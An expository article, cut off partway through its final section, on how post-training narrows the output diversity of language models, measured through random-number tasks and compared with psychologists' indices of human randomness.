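# Measuring the loss of output diversity in post-trained language models with tests of human randomness

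## Post-training and the spread of a model's answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers, and the spread of those answers over many repetitions is the model's stochastic diversity. Developers turn a raw model, or base model, into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This narrows the spread, sometimes so much that one or a few answers take most of the probability, which is called collapse. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, while the base model came much closer to an even spread.

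People are poor at this task too. For decades psychologists have asked volunteers to name a random number or call out a random series, and have devised indices to measure how far the results depart from chance. Such tasks suit the study of language models because the correct distribution can be calculated. A thousand fair picks from ten numbers should give each number about a hundred times, whereas nobody knows how varied a thousand stories about a lighthouse should be. It is harder to establish whether a lack of variety in number picks predicts anything about stories or opinions.

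### How a model arrives at an answer

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, fragments of words or digits. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". In a simplified vocabulary of four words, the probabilities for the next word are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

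A complete answer therefore has a probability of its own, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of stopping after the last one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computes this for every number n that a model could give in reply to a request for a random one:

P(n) = P(tokens of n | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, n)

The stopping term distinguishes the answer "1" from "17", which begins with the same digit. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to one over the permitted range, form the model's answer distribution, and each reply is a single draw from it. A user who asks once and gets 17 cannot tell whether the model gives 17 to one user in thirty or to nearly all of them. Ansari could compute the probabilities because anyone can download the models. If a developer keeps the probabilities hidden, researchers have to send the same prompt hundreds of times and count the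 answers.

Two kinds of setting alter the odds before each draw. The network's raw output is a score u for every token, and the temperature T governs how the software turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate words, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities (0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23), but their ranking stays the same.

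Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the example, k = 2 would leave only "all" and "the", at 0.57 and 0.43, while p = 0.9 would also keep "your".

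A low temperature can hide the diversity of a model's answers, so a fair comparison has to use the same sampling settings for every model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every version of the open model Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. Outside researchers cannot always choose these settings. For example, Anthropic returns an error to anyone who sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

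### What post-training does to a base model

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses a large collection of instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to predict these responses token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from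 Human Feedback* (2025) describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or computer code. The model makes many attempts, a program grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions in supervised fine-tuning, about 200,000 preference pairs in DPO and about 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning. Here, "post-trained model" means a model that has been through any of these stages; papers also use "aligned", "instruct" or "instruction-tuned". Every stage moves probability towards some answers and away from others, so some narrowing is expected, but researchers disagree about which stage causes most of it.

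### Measuring the spread

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy, H, is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all N possible answers are equally likely. Few people have a feel for nats, so it helps to take the exponential, exp(H). This gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

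Total variation distance compares two distributions, p and q:

TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into another. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

A fair choice among the ten digits has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and an effective number of ten. If a model instead gives one digit 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other nine, about 1.1% each, its entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 4.50 = 0.54 nats. Its effective number is exp(0.54), or about 1.7, so it has in effect fewer than two answers even though it can still produce all ten digits. Its distance from the fair choice is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten options.

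Real models cover most of this range. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities that several models assign to the digits 0 to 9 as the first token of a supposedly uniform pick. The last two rows of the table give the results of applying the formulas to the paper's figures for Olmo 3. Gu, De and colleagues made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 answer without reasoning first.

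| Distribution over ten digits | Likeliest digit | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair choice | 10% | 2.30 | 10.0 | 0 |
| One digit at 90%, the rest equal | 90% | 0.54 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 14% | 2.26 | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version | 69% | 1.01 | 2.7 | 0.65 |

Entropy can show that a model's answers have narrowed, but a distance is needed to show whether they have moved towards or away from a particular target. For example, a model that puts 90% of its probability on 3 and another that puts 90% on 7 have the same entropy, but the distance between them is 0.89.

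Raising the temperature also has a limited effect on a strong favourite. In the 90% case, the favourite is 81 times as likely as each rival. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of that ratio, so the favourite is still nine times as likely as each rival and has half the total probability. Small samples, by contrast, can make a distribution look less uniform than it is. A hundred draws from a perfectly fair ten-way choice will, by chance, show a distance from uniform of about 0.12 on average, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish the Olmo base model from a fair choice.

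*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applies the same exponential to single tokens to estimate how many next tokens are effectively open to a model at each point in a text. This number is the branching factor. Post-training typically reduces it by a factor of two to five, and near the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor doesn't measure how much answers differ in meaning, since two answers can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

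### Asking many times, or asking for many numbers

An experimenter who wants a thousand random numbers from a model can send the same prompt in a thousand independent calls or request all thousand numbers in one prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tried both methods with eleven models and explain why the results can differ. Independent calls all sample from the same fixed distribution of answers. As the number of calls N grows, the sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so more calls measure the gap between the model's distribution and the target more precisely but don't reduce it.

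In a sequence task, each item can depend on the ones before it. If the model has not yet used 4, for example, it can add one. This evens out the frequencies but destroys the independence that makes a series random. The digits 0 to 9 listed in order are equally frequent but entirely predictable. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports this tradeoff for Llama 3.1 8B, where independent calls landed far from the target distribution and items within lists were strongly correlated. Entropy computed only on the frequencies would miss this correlation, so sequences also need indices that measure order. A conversation in which the user keeps requesting another number is also a sequence task, because the model can still see its earlier answers.

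Psychologists have used both designs on people. As Ansari recounts, Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by, once each, for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind; in that study and three earlier ones combined, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. This design corresponds to independent calls to a model. Towse and colleagues had adults choose numbers at random repeatedly, from 1 to 6 or from 1 to 10, and examined each person's long series, as a sequence task does with a model.

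Repeated calls to one model are only loosely comparable to the answers of 1,770 passers-by. Each person might give the same favourite digit every time, and the crowd's answers would still vary because people have different favourites. A thousand calls to one model are more like asking one person a thousand times and erasing their memory after each answer, which no psychologist can do. Comparing the two distributions is a legitimate test of whether one model reproduces the variety found across a population, but failing it does not show that the model varies less than an individual person does.

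### What to compare a model with

Measuring a loss of diversity requires a baseline. The three in common use are the uniform distribution, the spread of answers in a human population, and the model's own base version, and they can rank the same models differently. Ansari had models choose a number from 1 to 30. The post-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B ended up at a distance of 0.739 from uniform and the post-trained OLMo 2 7B at 0.520, so Qwen does worse against the uniform baseline. But the Qwen base model was already at 0.498, while the OLMo base model was at 0.063. Post-training therefore increased the distance by 0.457 for OLMo and only 0.241 for Qwen. Distance from uniform is useful for choosing a model to generate random numbers, but studying the effect of post-training requires a comparison with the base model.

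When people are the baseline, a model that spreads its answers evenly fails the test. A model that gave each digit exactly 10% of the time would be at least 0.18 away from Kubovy and Psotka's respondents because of the 7s alone. Those respondents weren't wrong to favor 7, since they were asked for the first number that came to mind, not a random one. An even spread is also the wrong target wherever a real population is uneven. Zhao and colleagues asked models for descriptions of people in coats, with racial and ethnic shares taken from the US census: 57.5% White, 20.0% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have an effective number of 3.3 groups out of five and a distance of 0.375 from an even split, so it would seem seriously biased if scored against a uniform distribution.

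The base model is the natural baseline for studying the effects of training, so Karouzos and colleagues report the diversity of each later stage as a percentage of the base model's. It is not a standard of correctness, because a base model has its own quirks and some of its variety consists of mistakes. Base models also need a different prompt. Ansari showed them two sample questions with answers and let them continue the pattern, but gave the post-trained models an ordinary request with the first word of the reply already filled in. Some of any measured difference between the models may come from this difference in prompts.

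### When a narrow distribution is the right one

For a question with one correct answer, the ideal distribution has an effective number of one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model gets 56% of its attempts right and the reasoning version 93%. Much of the lost variety was wrong answers, so losing it was desirable. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the removal of wrong answers from real narrowing by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost diversity was real narrowing by this measure. The figure was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format, so harmless variety can be lost even on a task with strict pass criteria.

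In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) propose counting two responses as different only when a user would find the difference meaningful for the task. Solutions to a mathematics problem may then vary in method but should agree in the result, while stories should vary in plot and setting, not only in vocabulary. Where many answers are acceptable, a narrow distribution is a defect, but few users notice it. The loss shows only across many outputs, and each user sees one draw, which is often better than what the base model would have produced. In the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives this as a reason the problem persists.

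A prompt that explicitly asks for a random choice leaves no such room for interpretation. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't benefit from studying its habits. The attacker's best plan is to strike the server the patrol inspects least, which succeeds with probability 1 − min p(i), where p(i) is the probability that the patrol inspects server i. Against a patrol that chooses uniformly, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls, the success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison doesn't include the models' base versions, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to post-training.

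## How psychologists measure people's failures of randomness

When many people each make one choice, psychologists only need to count the answers. A long series of choices from one person can depart from chance in many more ways, so psychologists have devised more than a dozen indices to measure these departures. Some of the indices barely distinguish human series from random ones.

### One choice from each person

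In Kubovy and Psotka's study, 28.4% of respondents chose the digit 7, nearly three times the share expected by chance. Only 2.2% chose 1, according to *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (Grigoriev, 2024), a review of how human-made numbers differ from random ones. YouGov's *Seven is the most random number* reports that 33% of people in a British poll who wrote down a number from 1 to 10 wrote 7, and that respondents tended to avoid 1, 2, 9 and 10.

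Kubovy and Psotka doubted that 7 had any special appeal of its own, so they varied the question. The writer Ian Leslie describes the results. When they asked for a number from 6 to 15, the share choosing 7 fell to 17%. When they asked for a number in the twenties, 28% of people chose 27, the same share that had chosen 7 in the original range, but when they asked for one in the seventies, only 15% chose 77. When the experimenter casually mentioned 7 as an example, its share dropped to 16.6%. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. Choosing 7 normally seems spontaneous, but it looks like copying if the experimenter has just mentioned it.

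The wording of a question can also make an answer more popular. Grigoriev reports that when Kubovy asked for the first "one-digit number" that came to mind, instead of the first "digit", the share choosing 1 rose from 2.2% to 18.0%. Presumably the word "one" made people think of the number.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, turned the idea of a random-looking answer into a formula. They score each number x by comparing its probability under a random process with its probability under a process that follows some rule:

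random(x) = log [P(x | random) / P(x | regular)]

For the digits 0 to 9, the rules are to draw from the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 5, the powers of 2, or the "endpoints" 0, 1 and 9. A plain random draw is also included to allow for noise, which makes eight possibilities with equal weight. Since 7 belongs to none of the special sets, its probability is 1/8 × 1/10 = 0.0125 under the regular process and 0.1 under the random one, a ratio of 8. The ratio is about 1.3 for 6, which is both even and a multiple of 3, and about 0.7 for 1. So 7 is the single digit that gives the strongest evidence of randomness.

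These scores rank the ten digits in almost the same order as people's choices did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This correlation is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the data were already public when Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the sets. For example, they counted 1 as an endpoint even though the range starts at 0. Without that rule, 1 would score as high as 7.

An account based on arithmetic alone also predicts the same favourite number everywhere, but Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, cite studies in which people chose 9 more often than 7 in Nigeria and chose 3 most often in Turkey. As a compromise, they suggest that culture determines which properties of numbers people notice, and that people then avoid numbers with many of those properties. This could be right, but it would be hard to test unless someone measured those properties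 separately from the choices they are meant to explain.

### A long series from one person

In a 1972 review of 15 experiments, Wagenaar defined a series task as one in which normal adults are explicitly told to produce a random series too long to memorise, with no stimulus or feedback apart from a pacing signal. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, ran a large version online. Participants made 200 choices by clicking on the digits 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid, one each time a metronome sounded, every 1.5 seconds. The instructions compared the task to drawing a number from a hat, putting it back and shuffling. Without such an explanation, a poor score might only show that someone had misunderstood the word "random".

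People's best-documented error is avoiding repetition. In a series of 25 random digits, there are 24 chances for a digit to repeat the one before it. The probability that none does is 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. Grigoriev recounts that when Boland and Hutchinson asked students for 25 digits, 70% of them produced no immediate repeats.

People also tend to cycle, using every available item before repeating any. Someone choosing numbers from 1 to 6 may well name all six in the first six answers, which happens with a fair die about 1.5% of the time. Boland and Hutchinson's students also favored balance, with 49% placing 12 or 13 of their 25 digits in the lower half of the range, compared with the 31% expected by chance.

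People also often produce counting strings such as 3-4-5. In an early study by Chapanis, falling strings such as 9-8-7 were more common than rising ones. *Not all numbers are equal* (Towse, Loetscher and Brugger, 2014) reports that adults choosing from 1 to 10 favour small numbers, while children, most of them aged 8 to 11, favour relatively large ones.

With only two options, people switch too often. A fair coin changes from heads to tails or back on half of all flips, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that people inventing coin flips switch about 60% of the time. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also analysed data from a 1937 Zenith corporation radio programme, which invited listeners to receive binary sequences that psychics tried to send. The 20,099 responses, each five symbols long, had no systematic relation to the psychics' sequences, but they strongly favoured certain patterns. A model in which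 people try to keep every recent stretch balanced between the two symbols reproduced most of these preferences. However, people wrote perfectly alternating sequences much less often than the model predicted, apparently because they recognised alternation as a pattern.

### Why people get it wrong

The older explanations treat producing a random series as hard mental work. The psychologist Alan Baddeley proposed that people follow familiar routines, such as counting upwards, while monitoring their output and switching routines when it starts to look too regular. Both monitoring and switching use a limited mental capacity. Lancaster University's *Random generation performance* describes the main evidence, Baddeley's 1966 finding that series become steadily more patterned as people have less time for each choice. Series also become less random when people do another task at the same time. For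 this reason, psychologists have used random generation to study mental control in patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

Limited memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because a person who avoids repeating a digit has to remember saying it. Grigoriev cites a hypnosis experiment in which poorer memory seems to have weakened repetition avoidance and improved the series. Towse and Neil (1998), in *Analyzing human random generation behavior*, mention similarly that patients with amnesia avoided repeats less than other people. They also note that a faster pace increases counting but leaves repetition avoidance almost unchanged. Limited capacity therefore seems to explain the counting better than the lack of repeats.

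In a newer theory, people generate each item by taking a small step from the last one and tend to keep moving in the same direction. To test this, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked participants for random heights of British men or women, once as if all heights were equally common and once according to how common each height actually is. Most people's answers were closer to a bell curve in the second case. Earlier theories had not predicted this because they assume that people only try to be unpredictable.

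People still made the usual errors. Only 1.5% of answers repeated the previous height, compared with an expected 4.3%. Once repeats were removed, 22% of answers were one unit away from the previous height, compared with an expected 7%. People changed direction on 47% of steps, compared with an expected 65%. The researchers calculated the expected values by shuffling each person's answers 10,000 times, so a preference for certain heights couldn't have produced the differences.

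In a second experiment, participants learned a set of syllables arranged in a row or a grid and then produced them at random. They again repeated syllables and changed direction too rarely, although they could not have had an earlier habit of reciting these syllables. They also moved to a neighbouring syllable too often with the row (46% of steps against 29%), but not reliably so with the grid. A sampling model with momentum fitted the data better than a computer model of Baddeley's account. The comparison left out a third theory, in which a mental controller suppresses the strongest associations between items, because nobody had written it as a computer model.

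Some psychologists think it is unfair to call people's expectations about randomness a "bias". Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, start from the fact that people see only short stretches of random events and remember even less. In 20 flips of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, both 0000 and 0001 occur 1.06 times on average. But copies of 0000 can overlap, and a run of six zeros contains three of them, so they come in clumps. This leaves 0000 absent from about 53% of such series, compared with only about 25% for 0001. People who think long runs are rarer than other sequences of the same length are therefore right in the sense that fewer short series contain them.

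Warren and colleagues had 12 students watch 600 random binary digits in blocks of 20 and then produce 600 of their own. For each of the 16 possible four-digit patterns, the researchers counted the blocks in which it appeared at least once. The students' counts correlated at .971 with those of a random process. The students still underproduced runs on average, with an unbroken run of four appearing about 0.7 times per block instead of the 1.06 expected by chance. Most of that gap arose because the students lacked blocks with many such runs, which a person would rarely see anyway.

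This is a good defence of people's coin flips, but it doesn't apply to digits. About 92% of random 25-digit series contain an immediate repeat, so anyone who had seen even a few would know that repeats are normal.

### Indices for a series

Towse and Neil reviewed the indices then in use and wrote a program, RgCalc, to calculate them. In the formulas below, n is the length of the series, a is the number of available items, n(i) is the number of times item i appears, and n(ij) is the number of times item j directly follows item i.

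The redundancy index R measures how unevenly a person uses the items:

R = 100 × (1 − H / log₂ a), where H = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n(i) log₂ n(i)

H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, in bits instead of nats. R is 0 when all items are equally frequent and 100 when the person uses only one. In a long series where one of ten digits appears 90% of the time and the other nine are equally frequent, R is about 76. R does not depend on the order of the items.

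Evans's RNG index (the letters stand for random number generation) looks at pairs of neighbouring items:

RNG = Σ n(ij) log n(ij) / Σ n(i) log n(i)

The RNG index equals 1 when each item always has the same successor, and it is lower when the next item is harder to predict from the one before. Towse and Neil's article misprints the formula's denominator as n(ij) log n(i) instead of n(i) log n(i). Neil and Towse published the correction in *RGCalc*, and the program had always used the right version. The program treats the series as a loop by pairing the last item with the first. A related index, RNG2, applies the same calculation to items two places apart.

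The null-score quotient, NSQ, counts the pairs that never occur. If NS is the number of missing pairs, then:

NSQ = 100 × NS / (a² − 1)

It correlated at .97 with the RNG index in data from 93 people choosing among ten numbers, so reporting both adds little.

Adjacency, A, is the percentage of pairs whose members are neighbours on the number line, such as 4-5 or 7-6. With the digits 1 to 9, 16 of the 81 possible pairs are of this kind, so chance gives about 20%. The turning point index, TPI, counts the places where the series changes from rising to falling or back:

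TPI = 100 × turning points / [⅔ (n − 2)]

A low value suggests counting, and a high one suggests alternating between large and small numbers. Random series tend to score between 90 and 100. Another index, runs, is the variance in the length of the rising stretches.

The coupon score is the average number of responses a person needs to use every item once, with the count restarting after each complete set. For a random series drawn from a items, the expected score is a × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a), or 25.5 for nine digits. The repetition gap is the distance between one appearance of an item and the next, and researchers report its mean, median or mode. The median gap expected by chance for nine digits is 6.

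The phi index measures repetition at a chosen distance. It counts how often the first and last items match in blocks of a given length, and compares this with what the frequencies of shorter blocks would lead one to expect. Towse and Neil give the example of 100 binary responses with 60 zeros and 40 ones. The expected number of 0-0 pairs is 60 × 60 / 100 = 36, and of 0-1 pairs 60 × 40 / 100 = 24. The expected number of 0-0-1 triplets is then 36 × 24 / 60 = 14.4, where the 60 is the count of the middle zero that both pairs share. A chi-squared statistic sums up the differences between the observed and expected counts, and dividing by the series length T gives the index:

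φ = ±100 × √(χ² / T)

Phi is negative when there are too few matches. A person who invents 100 coin flips with 50 heads, and alternates 60 times when 50 would be expected, scores −20 for blocks of two. For digits, the program recodes the series once for each digit, with that digit as 0 and all others as 1, and pools the results. Phi moves closer to zero as the number of possible items grows, so values from tasks with different numbers of items are not comparable.

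A series can score very well on some of these indices and still be completely predictable. One example is the cycle 3-8-9-5-1-6-2-7-4 repeated 20 times, for a total of 180 digits. The table compares its scores with the average scores of random series of the same length.

| Index | Repeated cycle | Random series |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, R | 0 | about 1 |
| Adjacency, A | 22 | about 20 |
| Turning point index | 100 | 90 to 100 |
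| Coupon score | 9 | about 25.5 |
| Median repetition gap | 9 | 6 |
| Null-score quotient | 90 | about 11 |
| RNG index | 1 | about 0.35 |

The cycle has a perfect R, and its adjacency and turning points are about what chance would give. But after the first nine digits, anyone could predict the rest. This repetition shows up in the coupon score, the median gap and the two indices based on pairs.

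The right-hand column also shows that random series often do not score the ideal value on an index. A random series of 180 digits leaves out some pairs and repeats others several times, which raises the RNG index to about 0.35. Scores also depend on length. Random series drawn from nine different digits have an average R of about 10 when they are 20 digits long and about 1 when they are 200 long.

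Oomens and colleagues (2021) found in *RandseqR* that R, RNG, NSQ, TPI and phi all drifted as random series grew longer. But Grigoriev, who averaged over 10,000 simulated series at each length, found that TPI hardly changed. His result is safer to rely on because Oomens and colleagues analysed only one number series at each length. He advises generating random series with the same length and number of alternatives as the human ones and comparing the two sets directly.

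Scores also depend on the software. The package by Oomens and colleagues reports R as a proportion from 0 to 1, centres TPI on 0 and doesn't pair the last item with the first, so its default output does not match RgCalc's.

Towse and Neil also asked how many different failings the indices measure. They ran a principal components analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, on written series from the same 93 people. Four factors accounted for 66.9% of the variance:

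| Factor | Main indices |
|---|---|
| Equality of response usage | R, mean repetition gap, coupon score, RNG2 |
| Short repetitions | phi for blocks of 2 to 4, modal repetition gap |
| Prepotent associates (habitual strings such as 4-5-6) | runs, TPI, adjacency, RNG |
| Long repetitions | phi for blocks of 5 to 7, median repetition gap |

RNG and the median gap also contributed to the first factor. Ninety-three people is a small sample for this kind of analysis, as Towse and Neil acknowledge, but the result is evidence against using any single score for randomness, since a person may use all the numbers equally and still count in sequence too often.

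### Which indices detect people

Angelike and Musch tested which indices separate people from chance, which the factor analysis does not show. Their 830 participants, German speakers aged 18 to 87, each produced 200 digits. The researchers had turned away another 181 people for failing questions about the instructions and excluded 21 more, including one who admitted using a ten-sided die and one who gave the same answer 50 times in a row. Participants received €0.50, and the 30 with the most random series by coupon score won a further €5. Participants did not know in advance how the researchers would judge randomness.

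For comparison, Angelike and Musch took 830 series of the same length from random.org, a website that derives random numbers from atmospheric noise. For each index, they fitted a statistical model to predict from the score alone whether a series came from a person or from random.org. They repeated this 1,000 times on random samples of the data, each time testing the model on series not used to fit it. Random guessing would give a success rate of .50.

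| Measure, on all 200 digits | Correct classification |
|---|---|
| Phi index, blocks of 4 | .96 |
| Median repetition gap | .94 |
| Algorithmic complexity, depending on block length | .88 to .94 |
| Coupon score | .92 |
| Block entropy, depending on block length | .53 to .89 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression | .73 |
| Redundancy, R | .44 |

The turning point index, runs and adjacency also performed close to chance, at .59 or less. The best indices all measure how soon people return to a digit. Phi for blocks of four, for example, compares each digit with the one three places earlier, and people who are trying to use every digit in turn seldom repeat one that soon.

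Redundancy (R) did much better on short series. On the first 20 digits it classified .78 correctly, because people used the digits too evenly. A random series of 20 digits is uneven, with an average R of about 10. People can be much more even than that, since the most even series possible, with seven digits appearing twice and two appearing three times, has an R of 0.7. Over 200 digits a random series also becomes almost even, and the difference disappears. A researcher who reported only R on the full series would conclude that these people were random.

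Angelike and Musch ranked the indices by their sensitivity to human habits, and people asked for a long series rarely favor one digit strongly. R would still be one of the first indices to check for a source that does, such as a model that gives 7 most of the time, while adjacency might miss the problem.

The poor result for the turning point index is harder to reconcile with other work. Castillo and colleagues found too few changes of direction, whereas Grigoriev's review lists too many as a typical human trait. The keypad may be one reason. On a grid, 4 is next to 1 and 7 as well as 5, so a small hand movement is not always a small step in number. Castillo and colleagues' grid condition also weakened the preference for neighbours. However, an earlier study that Angelike and Musch cite found that clicking on a grid and speaking aloud gave similar scores.

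#### Complexity and compression

Angelike and Musch also tried measures from computer science that detect any regularity instead of a particular habit. Block entropy extends entropy from single digits to blocks of several digits. It needs long series because there are 9³ = 729 possible blocks of three digits and 6,561 of four. On the first 20 digits, it was hardly better than guessing. Even on 100 digits, it did no better than algorithmic complexity did on 20.

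Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given series. The series 1-2-1-2-1-2-1-2 is simple because "repeat 1-2 four times" describes it completely, even though its two digits are equally frequent. No method can calculate this length exactly for every series, so researchers estimate it for short blocks. They run many simple abstract computers, called Turing machines, and record how often each block is produced. The estimated complexity of a block is the negative logarithm of its frequency, so blocks that many machines produce count as simple. Angelike and Musch slid a window of up to ten digits along each series and averaged the estimates.

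The measure separated people's series from atmospheric noise very well, but people's series scored as more complex, so treating high complexity as good randomness would rank them above the noise. In a window of ten with only nine digits to choose from, the most complex blocks use each digit about once, as people do when they cycle through the digits. Participants who cycled faster tended to have higher complexity (the correlation between complexity and the coupon score was −.59).

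A variant called the block decomposition method, which gives less credit to repeated blocks, was even worse. People scored higher than noise at some block lengths and lower at others, with no difference at lengths in between. Angelike and Musch recommend against using it for series of the digits 1 to 9. They also advise against compression programs such as gzip, which look for repeated stretches and need more than a few hundred digits.

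#### Predicting the next digit

High classification rates might suggest that people are easy to predict, but one can recognise a whole series as human without knowing what comes next. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, used the same 830 series to test this. Their model gives each digit i a probability based on three habits:

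P(i) ∝ exp(ε r(i) + δ d(i) + β g(i))

Here r(i) is 1 if i would repeat the last digit and 0 otherwise, d(i) is the distance between i and the last digit, and g(i) grows with the time since the person last used i. Fitting the model gives the strength of each habit. A negative ε means that the person avoids repeats, a negative δ means that they prefer nearby digits, and a positive β means that they cycle through the digits. One version replaces g(i) with its logarithm, on the reasoning that a wait of 14 turns feels much like a wait of 12.

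An earlier model without the cycling term predicted the next digit correctly 14.09% of the time, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. The new model was correct 26.48% of the time. So cycling matters more than the habits that involve only the previous digit, but the new model still gets most digits wrong.

### Comparing one series with another

All the indices so far describe a single series. They would not detect that a person had memorised one good random series and recited it every time. The psychologist Allen Neuringer introduced two measures, C1 and C2, of how similar a person's responses are across separate series. Towse and Neil explain that researchers combine the responses from the different series into pairs, enter the pairs as a single sequence, and use its RNG and RNG2 scores as C1 and C2. The same check is useful when a language model writes a list in each of many independent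 calls, because each list might look random even if all the lists are the same.

Neuringer also showed that people can improve. After extensive feedback on the statistics of their two-choice series, participants eventually matched computer-generated random numbers, at least on the indices used in the feedback. It is hard to tell whether they had become more random in general or had learned to satisfy those particular indices.

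People who have had no such training keep the same habits from one series to the next. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to speak 300 random digits from 1 to 9, one per second, and to do it again 40 minutes later. They analysed the series from 115 people. For every possible pattern of up to six digits, they measured how often that pattern or a close one appeared in a series. Two patterns are closer the fewer digits one has to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one into the other. Two series count as similar if the same patterns are common or rare in both.

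This was enough to tell pairs of series by the same person from pairs by different people with an AUC of 96.5%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair looks more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing would give 50%. Twenty people came back after a week, and the method worked almost as well on their series, though a modest decline could easily go unnoticed with so few people.

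Preferences for single digits alone gave 91.8%, which is surprising because people had used the digits so evenly. Average redundancy (R), on a scale of 0 to 100, was 0.8 in the first series and 1.0 in the second, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The preferences were evidently too slight to show up in R, but each person had their own and kept them. For longer patterns, the researchers had to count near matches as well. When they counted only exact copies, performance for patterns of six digits fell to the level of guessing. People seem to return to a favourite pattern and alter it slightly each time.

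Schulz and colleagues checked whether the favourites were just familiar numbers. People's birth dates appeared no more or less often in their own series than in other people's. The same was true of telephone numbers and postal codes, though the data for these came from only 20 people. They conclude that each person generates the digits in their own way, which an average over many people would hide.

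## Single random choices by base and post-trained models

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, brought random-number prompts into the debate about post-training. Janus compared OpenAI's davinci, the base model of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Janus prompted the models for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the opening words of the reply, so the next token should be the number. Davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

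Changing the prompt's wording often changed which number text-davinci-002 favoured, but the model nearly always favoured one, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. The favoured number was usually 97, 33 or 42. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model favoured the highest number. Janus got fairly even answers only by making the prompt look like a Python session in which a program prints a random number.

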